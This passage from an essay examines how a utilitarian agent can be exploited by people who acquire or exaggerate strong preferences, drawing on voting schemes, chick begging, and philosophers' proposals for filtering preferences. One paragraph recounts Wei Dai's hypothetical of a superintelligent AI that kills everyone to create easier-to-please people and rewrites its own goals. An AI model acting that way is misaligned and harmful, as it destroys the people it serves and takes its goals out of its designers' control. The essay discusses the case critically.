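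Casella's analysis suggests that storing votes raises expected welfare if the committee is large enough, its members aren't too polarised, or it meets for long enough. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people in laboratory experiments cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. They didn't follow the pattern that theory recommends, but they still achieved almost all the gains it predicted.

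Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* that if each voter had one bonus vote to use in any of several contests, a minority with particularly strong preferences would win at least one contest 15% to 30% of the time. Total welfare would rise in 85% to 95% of those cases.

*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) tested both approaches on 647 Californians recruited online. The four propositions, which campaigners were preparing for the state's 2016 ballot, concerned bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on bonds. Each person divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was. Half the participants then got a bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted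 1.2, two weighted 1.5 or one weighted 2.

Neither scheme changed any of the four results. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group's answers and simulated the votes under four assumptions about how people behave. The table gives averages across these assumptions. The second and third rows show the share of the possible gain over random decisions that each method achieved.

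| | Bonus-vote group | Quadratic group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible gain under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible gain under the new scheme | 85% | 98% |
| Minority wins that came with a lower total | 11% | 31% |

The improvements are encouraging but not statistically significant. In simulations based on people's actual choices, welfare fell in 28% of the cases where the minority won under the bonus vote and 36% of those where it won under quadratic voting. One reason may be that 40% of the quadratic group chose the single heaviest vote, when only 24% should have done so according to the theory.

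Like range scaling, the 100 points gave everyone an equal say, however strongly they felt overall. Credits and storable votes do the same. They stop Ben from exaggerating everything at once, but they don't show whether he cares more than Ann. If he acquires a real aversion to humming, he will be willing to give up more of his other votes to stop it.

### Limiting how often Ben can complain

The agent can also set a quota for strong claims. Suppose the humming bothers Ben at 10 on the one day in ten when he has a migraine, and at 1 on other days. Only he can tell when he has a migraine. The odds are the same as in the earlier example, where one person in ten minded humming at 10, so the average total is again 0 if the agent believes every complaint and 2.1 if it ignores them all.

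Suppose instead that the agent lets him claim a migraine on exactly ten days in every hundred. A false claim now uses up one that he may need later, so he does best to save his claims for real migraines. If he has exactly ten migraines, the average daily total is 2.7, as high as if the agent knew which days he had them. If he has twelve, the humming continues on two migraine days, and the total over the hundred days is 252 instead of the 264 possible with that knowledge. If he has only eight, he makes two false claims, and the total is 270 instead of 276.

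Over time, these mistakes affect a smaller share of the days. The number of migraines in 100 days typically differs from the expected ten by about three, or 3% of the days. In 10,000 days it differs by about 30, or 0.3%. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a general result. If people face many independent copies of the same decision, and must make each claim as often as it would be true on average, the loss from their private information becomes negligible. The method needs no money, and groups can't manipulate it by colluding. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected one of the paper's bounds, but the share of lies still vanishes as the number of decisions grows.

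To set the quota, the agent has to know how often Ben gets migraines, so he would gain by convincing it in advance that he has them every other day. A quota also works badly for people whose needs never change. If humming hurts someone with an intensity of 10 every day, a quota of ten claims leaves 90 days of humming with a total of −6 each, or −540, whereas silence would give 0. The same quota would limit what Ben could gain by acquiring a permanent aversion, but only because the agent can't distinguish him from someone who has always suffered.

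### Why hungry chicks might beg honestly

Making a claim can also burden the claimant without anyone collecting a payment. Chicks beg for food by stretching, gaping and calling. A parent wants to feed the hungriest but also needs to save energy for its other young, so each chick wants more food than the parent should give it. In 1991, the biologist Charles Godfray proposed a model in which begging remains honest because it burdens the chick.

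*One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) sets out the model with Godfray's figures. A chick in condition *c* gains 1 − e^(−cz) in fitness, roughly its prospects of surviving and reproducing, from *z* units of food. Each unit reduces the parent's own direct fitness by 0.08. Chicks in better condition have a higher *c* and need less food. Because the parent passes on half its genes to each chick, parent and chick each count the other's gains and losses in fitness at one half.

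The parent therefore wants to stop feeding when the next unit of food would benefit the chick at a rate of 0.16, while the chick wants to continue until the rate falls to 0.04. If begging for each extra unit reduces the chick's net benefit by 0.12, the chick also wants to stop at 0.16, and the conflict disappears.

| Chick's condition | Food the parent wants to give | Food the chick wants if begging is free | Cost of honest begging |
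|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neediest) | 1.83 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| 3 (least needy) | 0.98 | 1.44 | 0 |

The harm that begging does to a chick is proportional to the parent's loss, so it resembles a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, except that nobody receives it. If the three kinds of chick are equally common, a parent that ignored begging would do best to give each chick 1.30 units of food. Honest begging directs the food better, which raises the average chick's gain from eating by 0.024. But the begging itself harms the average chick by 0.046, so both parents and chicks would be better off if the parents ignored it.

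Számadó and colleagues also show that chicks can beg honestly without losing any fitness if a given display reduces some chicks' fitness more than others'. Begging stays honest because exaggerating would lose a chick more fitness than it gained. Ben is in the same position under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, where he pays nothing as long as he tells the truth. According to *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives*, however, honest signals that don't reduce fitness are likely to last only where some individuals are far needier than others.

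### What experiments with birds have found

Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, tested directly whether begging more harms chicks. For two days, they fed pairs of starling chicks from 29 nests, giving both chicks in each pair the same amount of food. By delaying one chick's meals, they made it beg 3.7 times as long per session as the other. The chick that begged longer gained just as much weight, and they found no significant difference in stress hormones, immune system or signs of cell damage.

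Earlier experiments had consistently found that begging weakened the immune system, but Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suspect that many of those experiments put more stress on the chicks that were made to beg. The starling experiment is good evidence against large immediate harm to health, but it lasted only two days, and *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* reports harm that did not appear in the short term. The starling experiment also didn't test whether begging attracts predators or harms siblings.

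Begging may also reveal less than Godfray assumed. For *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) filmed 24 wild starling broods and scored 934 feedings. Hungrier chicks begged sooner and stretched higher, but knowing how soon a chick begged and how high it stretched removed only 3.3% to 4.1% of the uncertainty about how long it had gone without food. The displays reliably distinguished only very hungry chicks from well-fed ones. This might be enough for a parent, which typically chose a chick to feed within four seconds of arriving.

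Parents don't always reward begging, either. Caro, Griffin and colleagues compared 143 bird species in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (2016). In 17 of the 61 species with relevant data, parents didn't favour the chicks that begged most. In poor conditions, parents responded less to begging and more to size, perhaps because they couldn't save the whole brood. In *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent–offspring conflict* (1998), Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton used computer simulations and found that populations starting at Godfray's honest equilibrium quickly left it.

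Cuckoo chicks aren't related to the chicks whose food they take, so they lose little by exaggerating their need. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, cite earlier work in which one cuckoo's calls stimulated reed warblers as much as those of a whole brood. But when they played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, the males fed their young less often than without the recording, so an exaggerated signal may work only on those it has evolved to exploit.

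### Queues and forms

Governments and charities can use a similar method by making people queue, travel or fill in long forms to get aid, in the hope that only those who badly need help will bother. Economists call these burdens ordeals.

Suppose ten poor people would each gain 5 units of welfare from a grant and ten comfortable people would each gain 2, but there are only ten grants. If everyone applies and the agency draws lots, the expected total gain is 35. If each applicant has to spend a day in a queue, which lowers their welfare by 3, only the poor apply. Each has a net gain of 2, so the total is 20. All the grants go to the people who need them most, but the waiting takes away more welfare than the better targeting adds. If each poor person gained 20 from a grant instead, the total would be 170 with the queue and only 110 with the lottery. Ordeals like this queue therefore make sense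 only when applicants' needs differ greatly compared with the welfare lost in the ordeal.

They also assume that the burden is about the same for everyone. The burden of a day in a queue may be 3 for a healthy person but 25 for someone in severe pain, so the person who most needs the grant stays at home. A fee would exclude the poor in the same way. This problem doesn't arise in Godfray's model, where a given display is equally burdensome for every chick.

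### Claimants who cannot pay

A baby with colic can't pay Ann to stop humming, and neither can a dog that finds the sound painful. If the agent counts their feelings but charges them nothing, it has no protection against people who get what they want by creating or training such beings. If it counts only feelings that someone pays for, it ignores some of the strongest suffering.

A guardian could pay on behalf of those who can't pay themselves. Female hen harriers do something similar when they beg for food on behalf of their chicks. The male brings food but seldom visits the nest, so the female begs when he delivers it. In *Female begging calls reflect nutritional need of nestlings in the hen harrier*, Redpath, Thompson and Amar (2017) watched 42 nests in Scotland to find out whether she was begging for herself or her young, and linked her calls to the chicks' needs. She has good reason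 to represent those needs fairly, since the chicks are her own offspring. A dog's owner, however, might not pay to express the dog's strong preferences, because the owner might prefer to keep the money.

Charging the guardian works better against deliberate exploitation. In the heating example, the mind that suffered whenever Ann's house was warm raised Ben's utility by 0.61 and lowered Ann's by 1.79. If Ben were charged the equivalent of Ann's loss, he would lose more than he gained, so he wouldn't create the mind. This works only if the agent can trace the mind to him and he has enough money to pay.

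Giving every being its own credits would protect those without money, but it would also reward people for creating more beings. If Ben has 100 credits under quadratic voting, he can buy 10 votes. With ten copies of himself, each with 100 credits, he can buy 100. Even if the copies have to share his original 100 credits, each can buy about 3.2 votes with its 10, for a total of about 32. The agent would have to divide the votes among the copies, not just the credits, and a child born with nine siblings could reasonably object to the same rule.

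## Should some strong preferences be left out of the sum?

If the agent can't charge Ben for his aversion, it could refuse to count some or all of it. Philosophers have proposed several such filters, mostly to deal with cruelty, bigotry or extravagance rather than manipulation. To apply any of them, the agent needs a test for which feelings to ignore.

Three people make useful test cases. A Briton feels real pain at salmon photographs because of the alien's electrodes. Ben gave himself an aversion of 10 to humming because the agent rewards it. Rosa grew up in an unheated house and learned to want little. Suppose she and Ann have 10 hours of heating to share. Ann gets ln(1 + x) units of utility from x hours, and Rosa gets a fifth of what Ann would get from the same hours. A strict utilitarian agent gives Ann 9 hours and Rosa 1. Most people would want the agent to help the Briton, count Ben's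 aversion as 1 and give Rosa more heating.

### Offence at how other people live

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their "abominable worship". Mill answers that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and someone else's offence at his holding it, just as there is none between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it.

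Mill doesn't doubt that the offence is sincere. One of his examples is a mostly Muslim country whose people find the eating of pork revolting. He still thinks they shouldn't ban it, because the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. A strict utilitarian agent would have to weigh the offence against the harm of a ban. If 1,000 members of a minority would each lose 50 by giving up their worship, and 10 million neighbours are each offended at an intensity of 0.01, the total offence is 100,000 and the total loss is 50,000, so the agent would side with the neighbours.

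The comparison with the thief assumes that the purse belongs to its owner. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, finds similar circular reasoning in Mill's broader theory. Mill protects conduct that doesn't affect other people's interests, but by "interests" he means only those that ought to count as rights. If we drop that restriction, hardly any conduct is private, because almost everything a person does affects somebody.

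Mill's filter doesn't help Ann, since Ben can hear her humming. It would help her only if he were upset that she hums at home, where he can't hear her. It would also exclude the Briton's distress at learning that a stranger has photographed a salmon in private, even though the electrodes make learning of it painful too. Mill also argues for restraint because the public usually interferes wrongly when it interferes with purely personal conduct. That supports a general rule of leaving people alone, but it doesn't show that the Briton's pain matters less.

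### Malice and mistakes

In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi proposes two filters. One replaces people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for making a choice. If part of Ben's aversion came from a false belief that Ann hums to annoy him, the agent would ignore that part.

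The other filter removes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if people would still have them after careful thought. Harsanyi argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of spite. Without this filter, a large enough audience can justify cruelty. If 1,000 spectators each get 0.01 units of pleasure from watching a man suffer 5 units of pain, their total pleasure of 10 units outweighs his pain.

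Harsanyi would have liked a general theory of which interests are legitimate. He credits the philosopher Leonard Nelson with distinguishing legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, but notes that Nelson gave no clear criterion. In the office example, excluding the motives on Harsanyi's list protects the wrong person. Once Ann had come to resent being silenced, the agent let her hum despite Ben's aversion of 10. Resentment is on the list but a dislike of noise isn't, so if the agent ignores Ann's resentment, silence totals 0 and the agent keeps Ann silent.

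### Preferences about other people

Ronald Dworkin would filter preferences by what they are about. As BLTC Research explains, his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) separates personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. My wish to be rich should count, but my wish that you be poor should not. Dworkin argues that counting external preferences would count some people's interests twice.

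Suppose Ben's aversion is still 1, but he has three friends who work elsewhere and want him to have a quiet office. If each friend's wish has an intensity of 1.5, the total for silence is 5.5, against 4 for humming. Dworkin's filter removes the friends' wishes, so the total for silence falls to 1 and the humming continues.

The charge of double counting is persuasive if the friends' preferences only express what they think Ben should have. It is weaker if his discomfort makes them unhappy, because the agent would then be counting four people's feelings once each. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* includes the happiness people feel at seeing others do well, but excludes concern for others that doesn't affect how they themselves feel. An agent that counts only felt preferences already ignores such concern.

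Dworkin's filter does not exclude Ben's acquired aversion, since it is about what he himself hears. The filter can also encourage people to acquire more such aversions. Suppose Carl wants Ann silenced because he dislikes her. The agent ignores that wish, but if his dislike makes her humming give him a headache, he now has a personal preference for silence, which the agent counts. Chang (2000) discusses personal preferences based on external ones separately in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*.

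The economist James Mirrlees suggested another test. Sen and Williams discuss a man who doesn't want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that a woman shouldn't read it. If the man could simply decide not to be unhappy about her reading it, Mirrlees would ignore the effect on him. Under this test, the Briton's preference would still count, because he can't switch off his electrodes. Ben's would count too if he can no longer get rid of his aversion.

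### Laundering preferences

Goodin defends filtering preferences in general, which he calls "laundering" them. Dworkin would use legal rights to block decisions that are likely to result from external preferences. Goodin objects that this acts too late, because a government that weighs people's wish to humiliate someone has already shown that person disrespect. Rights also don't stop the unwanted preferences from influencing decisions that no right covers. If Ann had a right to hum, Ben's aversion could still get her moved to a worse desk.

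Goodin tries to justify laundering by appealing to what people want. He argues, for example, that people might agree to ignore each other's meddlesome preferences. Suppose Ann hums and Ben whistles, and each gets 4 from their own noise and loses 1 from the other's. If the agent ignores both aversions, each ends up with 3. If both people acquire aversions of 10 and the agent counts them, it silences both people and each gets 0. They would therefore do well to agree in advance that such aversions won't count. But someone born with an aversion of 10 would end up at −6 under this agreement, and has no reason to accept it.

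Another argument concerns people's preferences about their own preferences. An addict, for example, may crave a drug and wish that he didn't. Goodin would count only the preferences a person wishes to have. Oddly, the agent would then ignore the Briton's aversion to salmon photographs, because he would love to be rid of it, but give full weight to Ben's, because Ben is happy with his. Goodin could reply that the Briton also wants relief for as long as the electrodes remain. But if the agent counts that wish, it is counting his pain again. Goodin also concedes that if preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish not to have a craving can't override the strong craving.

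He even argues that a sadist's own preferences count against him. Kicking a man satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist has a reason to want the government to respect that dignity. But this argument applies only to sadists who enjoy humiliating people, since one who simply enjoys the sight of pain doesn't need his victim to have any special standing.

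Groups may also launder some preferences without the agent's help. Goodin cites a study of Thai village meetings, where people often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, as the community's interests became more important during the discussion. Asking people to state their claims in public might therefore discourage selfish ones. Ben could avoid a public discussion by saying that silence would help everybody concentrate. Talking in public also wouldn't change what a scanner shows about his feelings.

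### Expensive tastes

In 1981, Dworkin described a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and rare old claret. An agent that wanted everyone to be equally happy would have to give Louis extra money, since he now needs more than other people do to be as happy. Dworkin used the example to argue against the ideal of equal welfare.

Louis does worse with a strict utilitarian agent than with one that equalises welfare. Suppose he and Ann share 10 units of food, and each gets ln(1 + x) units of utility from x units. Either agent gives them 5 each. Louis then develops a taste that makes him need three times as much food for the same satisfaction, so his utility becomes ln(1 + x/3). The agent that equalises welfare raises his share to 7.5. The strict utilitarian agent lowers it to 4, because at 5 units each, extra food now adds less to his utility than to Ann's.

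Louis does better if going without wine hurts him. Suppose wine gives him a pleasure of 1, going without it causes him suffering of 10, and buying it uses up 6 units of food. The agent buys the wine and divides the remaining 4 units equally. Compared with before he developed the taste, Louis's utility rises from 1.79 to 2.10, Ann's falls from 1.79 to 1.10, and the total falls from 3.58 to 3.20. If he developed the taste because the agent would satisfy it, he has exploited the agent.

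In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), John Rawls compares someone content with milk, bread and beans to someone who is distraught without expensive wines. He argues that people help form their own ends and can adjust them to what they can reasonably expect to have. People with cheap tastes have presumably done this already, so it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the consequences of poor foresight or self-discipline. Rawls would give people fair shares of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, regardless of how intensely they want more.

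Dworkin similarly favours equal shares of resources. Louis may drink claret, but he must buy it out of his own share. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treats like handicaps. This exception separates two of our test cases. The Briton would be glad to lose his aversion, so he may have a claim to help, while Ben is pleased with his and has no such claim. Goodin's rule made the agent ignore the Briton because he wished to be rid of his feeling, whereas Dworkin's exception makes the agent help him for the same reason.

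G. A. Cohen objected in 1989 that people may fully endorse a taste they never chose. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul can afford to fish, but he can't help hating it. Under Dworkin's theory, Paul gets nothing extra. Cohen would subsidise his photography, because Paul isn't responsible for his expensive taste. Cohen would give nothing to Louis, who is responsible for his.

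Richard Arneson gave a similar reply in the same year. He agreed that Louis has no claim to extra money, but argued that this supports giving people equal opportunities for welfare, not equal resources. If two people start with equally good prospects and one of them voluntarily cultivates an expensive taste, he can't complain if he ends up less happy. But if he didn't choose the taste, his prospects were worse from the start. Voorhoeve explains that Arneson equates welfare with the satisfaction of ideally rational preferences about one's own life. Rosa's claim would therefore depend on what she would want after thinking clearly, not on what she learned to accept because of the cold.

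Cohen and Arneson's test comes closer than the earlier ones to excluding Ben's preference, but choosing a taste is different from acquiring it because it is rewarded. A violinist who has trained her ear for years may find off-key humming unbearable. She chose the training, but she would have chosen it even if nobody rewarded her sensitivity, so she isn't exploiting the agent. A child whose family has learned that hating noise gets them what they want may pick up the same aversion without choosing it. The child isn't to blame, but the aversion exists only because agents reward it.

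The agent also has to find out what happened. Suppose it counts an aversion of 10 in full if it befell Ben, and as 1 if he cultivated it. If the agent thinks the probability that he cultivated it is *p*, it expects to count

p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p.

This is less than Ann's 4 only if *p* is above two thirds. If the agent is less certain than that, Ben still gets his silence. An agent that is more certain will sometimes be wrong, and will then allow humming beside someone who was born unable to bear it.

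### Counting only feelings from before a certain date

With a fixed date, the agent would not have to investigate people's pasts. It could record everyone's feelings on 1 January and ignore later changes. If Ben's aversion was 1 on that day, he would gain nothing by raising it to 10 in February.

Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, shows how a machine might adopt such a rule by itself. He imagines a superintelligent AI that maximises the satisfaction of everyone who ever exists. It might kill everyone alive today and create people who are easier to please. To prevent this, its designers could have it count only the people alive when it makes each decision. But then its goals would change as people were born and died. It could best serve its current goals by rewriting itself to always count only the people alive at the time of the rewrite. Dai doubts that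 the people alive at one arbitrary moment should shape the whole future.

People born later would then count only as far as the earlier generation cared about them. Commenters on Dai's essay pointed out that many people do care about future generations. But suppose humming will cause a child born next year to suffer at an intensity of 10, and Ann and Ben each care about that suffering at an intensity of 0.5. The agent puts the total for humming at 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and allows it. If it also counted the child's pain in full, the total would be −8.

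Dai also mentions Robin Hanson's idea of taking into account everyone who has lived, will live or could live. A commenter objected that every logically possible set of preferences has an exact opposite, so they would all cancel out if given equal weight.

Under the date rule, the agent also ignores honest changes of mind. If Ann gets bored with humming and her enjoyment falls from 4 to 0.5, the agent still values the humming at 3, though the true total is −0.5. Another commenter described a friend who cared about nothing but heroin while he was addicted to it. If the date fell during his addiction, the agent would still treat heroin as his greatest wish long after he had recovered. And if the agent announced the date in advance, Ben could acquire his aversion the day before.

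A waiting period is more flexible. Suppose the agent counts a new feeling only after it has lasted a year, and our figures for the office are yearly totals. Ben would have to hear the humming for a year with an aversion of 10, which hurts him by 9 more than before. After that, silence would spare him only 1 a year, so he would need more than nine years of it to come out ahead, which is a strong deterrent. But someone who develops a painful sensitivity through illness also has to wait a year, during which the total is −6 instead of 0.

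The table shows how the main filters treat our three people. We assume that the agent knows everything each test requires, and that the date is before the alien's visit and before Ben changed.

| What the agent ignores | Briton's pain | Ben's aversion counts as | Rosa's heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence at private conduct | Ignored if the picture is private | 10 | 1 hour |
| Malice and mistakes | Counted | 10 | More, if she would want it after careful thought |
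| Preferences about other people | Counted when he sees a picture | 10 | 1 hour |
| Preferences people wish they lacked | Ignored | 10 | 1 hour |
| Tastes people cultivated | Counted | 1 | 1 hour, or more on Arneson's view |
| Feelings newer than the date | Ignored | 1 | 1 hour, if she was already used to the cold |

Only the last two filters reduce Ben's claim, because they consider how or when he acquired his preference. Ignoring cultivated tastes works better, but it relies on facts about people's histories that a scanner wouldn't show. Most of the filters do nothing for Rosa, whose problem is that she feels too little. Sen and Williams note that under a severely oppressive regime, people may not dare to desire freedom, or may lack the experience to want it. They also criticise the idea that something matters only if somebody wants it at least slightly. On that view, freedom could be very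 important to a person with a faint wish for it, but worthless as soon as that wish died.

### Changing the preference instead

The agent could also try to change people's strong preferences instead of leaving them out of the sum. Zinke argues that this is sometimes right. If your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, you should probably encourage her to take up something else. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon together, and one wants the sea and the other the mountains, both can be satisfied only if at least one of them changes their preference.

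But Zinke also imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they long for it to be even. An agent that cares only about satisfying preferences should plug everyone into the machine. People may strongly object, but the machine can remove their objection first.

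She considers a rule that would allow the agent to change people's preferences only if it can't satisfy the ones they have. This fits both the pop star and the honeymoon, and it keeps people out of the machine. But preference utilitarianism offers no reason to favour the preferences people already have. The natural reason is that people should shape their own desires, but accepting it means valuing autonomy for its own sake. Hardship has already changed what Rosa wants, somewhat as the machine would. If satisfaction is all that matters, it's hard to explain why the agent should restore her wish for a warm house instead of leaving her content with a cold one.

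An agent that adds up felt intensities does have a reason to restore it. With Rosa as she is, the best division of the heating gives a total of 2.44. If she enjoyed warmth as much as Ann does, they would get 5 hours each, for a total of 3.58. But the agent would have no reason to stop there, so its attempt to help someone who wanted too little could turn her into a utility monster. If it made Rosa enjoy warmth five times as much as Ann does, it would give her 9 hours, for a total of 12.21.

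Removing aversions works better in the office, if Ben accepts it. Suppose the agent can cure any aversion to humming, but each cure uses up resources worth 2 units of utility. With Ben's original aversion of 1, the agent wouldn't cure him, because humming totals 3 without a cure and 2 with one. If he raises his aversion to 10, the agent compares silence, which totals 0, with a cure followed by humming, which totals 4 − 2 = 2. It cures him, so he loses his original annoyance while other people lose the resources. He has still exploited the agent, but the total falls only from 3 to 2, where silence would have reduced it to 0, leaving aside whatever he lost in acquiring the aversion.

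Ben might not accept the cure. He could come to dread treatment as much as he hates humming, and a strict utilitarian agent would have to count that dread too. The Briton's case is much easier because he wants the electrodes out.

### Whether a filtered sum is still utilitarian

An agent that filters out some preferences still adds up utilities and judges actions by their outcomes. But it may have given up what Sen and Williams call "welfarism", the claim that the value of an outcome depends only on people's utilities. Goodin thinks the agent can filter and still be welfarist, because facts about why people want things, and what else they want, are also information about their utilities. This defence is reasonable when the agent ignores a preference that conflicts with a person's own deeper wishes. It is less convincing when the agent ignores a taste because its holder is to blame for it,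 since blame isn't part of how well anyone's life goes.

Calling the result "utility" doesn't settle whether some preferences should be left out. Sen and Williams discuss a proposal by the economist Peter Hammond, who revises people's utilities to take account of rights, among other things, and still calls the result "utility". Hammond says that it may bear little relation to what individuals prefer. If utility can be redefined this freely, an agent could be said to maximise almost anything.

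Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can filter out much less. Harsanyi can refuse to help a sadist get what he wants, because he thinks utilitarians have no duty to satisfy malicious wishes. But if the sadist suffers when he doesn't get it, his suffering is as bad for him as anyone else's is for them, and a hedonist has to count it. Hedonists can ignore preferences that nobody feels and false reports of pain. They may also adopt a rule of refusing some real claims if the rule prevents more pain than it causes, but the pain they refuse to relieve still counts as a loss.

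## Can a utilitarian commit to refusing?

Refusing a real claim can prevent pain only if people expect the refusal. Once Ben has an aversion of 10, refusing him only does harm, but he wouldn't have acquired the aversion if he had expected to be refused. An agent that picks the act with the best consequences now may choose differently from one that picks the policy with the best consequences after others have adapted to it.

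Harsanyi (1985), in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, defines the right act under act utilitarianism as the one with the highest expected utility in the existing situation. Under rule utilitarianism, the right act follows whichever rule would have the highest expected utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations. The strict utilitarian agent is an act utilitarian.

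### What refusing can achieve

Suppose many offices each have an Ann who hums and a colleague who will show an aversion of 10 to the humming if the agent always gives way. A share *q* of these colleagues are innocent, meaning they would have this aversion whatever the agent did. The others naturally have an aversion of 1 and would acquire an aversion of 10 only if that would make the agent give way. We assume that acquiring it is no burden, that everyone foresees the agent's policy, and that the agent can't tell the two groups apart.

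If the agent always yields, everyone has an aversion of 10 and the total is 0 in every office. If it always refuses, nobody acquires the aversion. The total is then 3 for each person deterred and −6 for each innocent one, for an average of

3(1 − q) − 6q = 3 − 9q.

This is better than yielding as long as *q* is below one third.

The agent can do much better by refusing only some claims, chosen at random. Acquiring an aversion of 10 to escape a loss of 1 is worthwhile only if the agent refuses less than 10% of the time, so a slightly higher rate deters people from doing it. If the agent refuses 11% of claims, the average total for an innocent person is 0.11 × −6 = −0.66, and the overall average is 3 − 3.66*q*. This is better than always yielding when *q* is below about 0.82.

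| Share who are innocent | Always yield | Always refuse | Refuse 11% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2.10 | 2.63 |
| 33% | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.50 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 0 | −5.10 | −0.29 |

If people can choose how strong an aversion to acquire, a flat refusal rate of 11% is too low, because an aversion of 5 also stops the humming and is worth acquiring at any refusal rate below 20%. To deter this, the agent has to refuse claims of size *a* slightly more often than 1/*a* of the time. Refusing an innocent person with an aversion of *a* lowers the total by *a* − 4, so the average loss per innocent person is about 1 − 4/*a*, which stays below 1 however strong the aversion. Someone with an aversion of 1,000 would face a refusal only about once in a thousand times.

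The assumption that people foresee the policy matters most. If they believe that the agent refuses only 5% of claims, they expect a loss of 0.5 and still acquire the aversion, and the average total is −0.66 for everybody. The policy also doesn't deter people who acquire an aversion without considering how likely refusal is. Refusing 11% of claims is worthwhile if it deters more than about 18% of all claimants, while always refusing is worthwhile only if it deters more than two thirds of them.

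Refusing also doesn't require the agent to provoke anyone. In the salmon debate, one participant objected that others were confusing ignoring a claim with flouting it. People who draw Muhammad because it offends are flouting a claim. Suppose a refusal brought Ben twice as much humming, and Ann got no pleasure from the extra humming. It would hurt him at 20, so the agent could halve its refusal rate to 5.5%. But the average total per innocent person would fall from −0.66 to −0.88, because Ann would hum only half as often.

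### Why the strict agent gives in anyway

The strict agent can announce the 11% policy and draw lots. But if the draw requires it to refuse someone with an aversion of 10, it yields, because yielding scores 0 and refusing scores −6. People who know this expect it to yield every time, so they acquire the aversion.

Statisticians face the same problem. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes researchers and policymakers who choose in advance how they will respond to data, then want to do something else once they see it. It calls a rule credible if the person who chose it never has a reason to deviate later. By this standard, the strict agent can credibly commit to always yielding but not to refusing 11% of claims.

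The policy is also hardest to carry out when it works perfectly. If it deters everyone who can be deterred, only innocent people still show an aversion of 10, so the agent knows that anyone it refuses has done nothing to deserve it.

A strict agent will sometimes refuse because yielding today would change what people do tomorrow. Yielding to an innocent person adds 6, and each additional person who acquires an aversion as a result subtracts 3, so the agent refuses if yielding would lead more than two others to acquire one. Yielding might have that effect in a small firm where everybody watches what Ben gets. It is unlikely to in a city where the agent makes thousands of decisions and no single one affects what people expect.

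Promising to refuse doesn't help the strict agent. In 1967 D. H. Hodgson asked whether perfect act utilitarians could keep agreements. An obvious answer is that they could, because if two of them agree to play tennis, each expects the other to come, and disappointing that expectation lowers utility. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* replies that they would have these expectations only if they could keep agreements, which is what Hodgson was asking. Likewise, nobody relies on the strict agent's promise to refuse, so it disappoints nobody by yielding.

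The agent could still commit itself before anyone makes a claim, for example by giving control of the office to a lot-drawing machine that it can't switch off. If 10% of the next 100 claimants are innocent, this single act raises total utility by 263, so a strict agent would do it. Without such a machine, the agent would have to change how it makes decisions, and it would then no longer be a strict utilitarian. Philosophers disagree about whether the changed agent's refusals would be right, or even rational.

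### Hare's two levels

In an essay that Sen and Williams reprint, R. M. Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person with plenty of time and full knowledge works out which act is best in a specific case. Hare imagines an archangel who can always think like this. At the everyday level, people follow fairly simple principles because they have less time and information than the archangel and are more prone to deceive themselves. An archangel bringing up ordinary children would teach them the principles that led to the best results in the situations they were likely to meet.

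Hare stresses that these principles are more than rules of thumb, which people break without regret. He says that well-brought-up children can't break their principles "without the greatest repugnance". The agent needs this kind of commitment. If Ben knows that a manager would find it repugnant to silence Ann because of a new complaint, he has little reason to acquire an aversion.

Such a manager will sometimes refuse an innocent person even though she could have worked out that yielding was better. Hare accepts this, and gives the example of a good man who can't bring himself to let down his closest friend on a rare occasion when he should. The man acts wrongly and even irrationally, but from the best of motives. Hare thinks educators must put up with such cases, because an upbringing that prevented them would cause more mistakes elsewhere.

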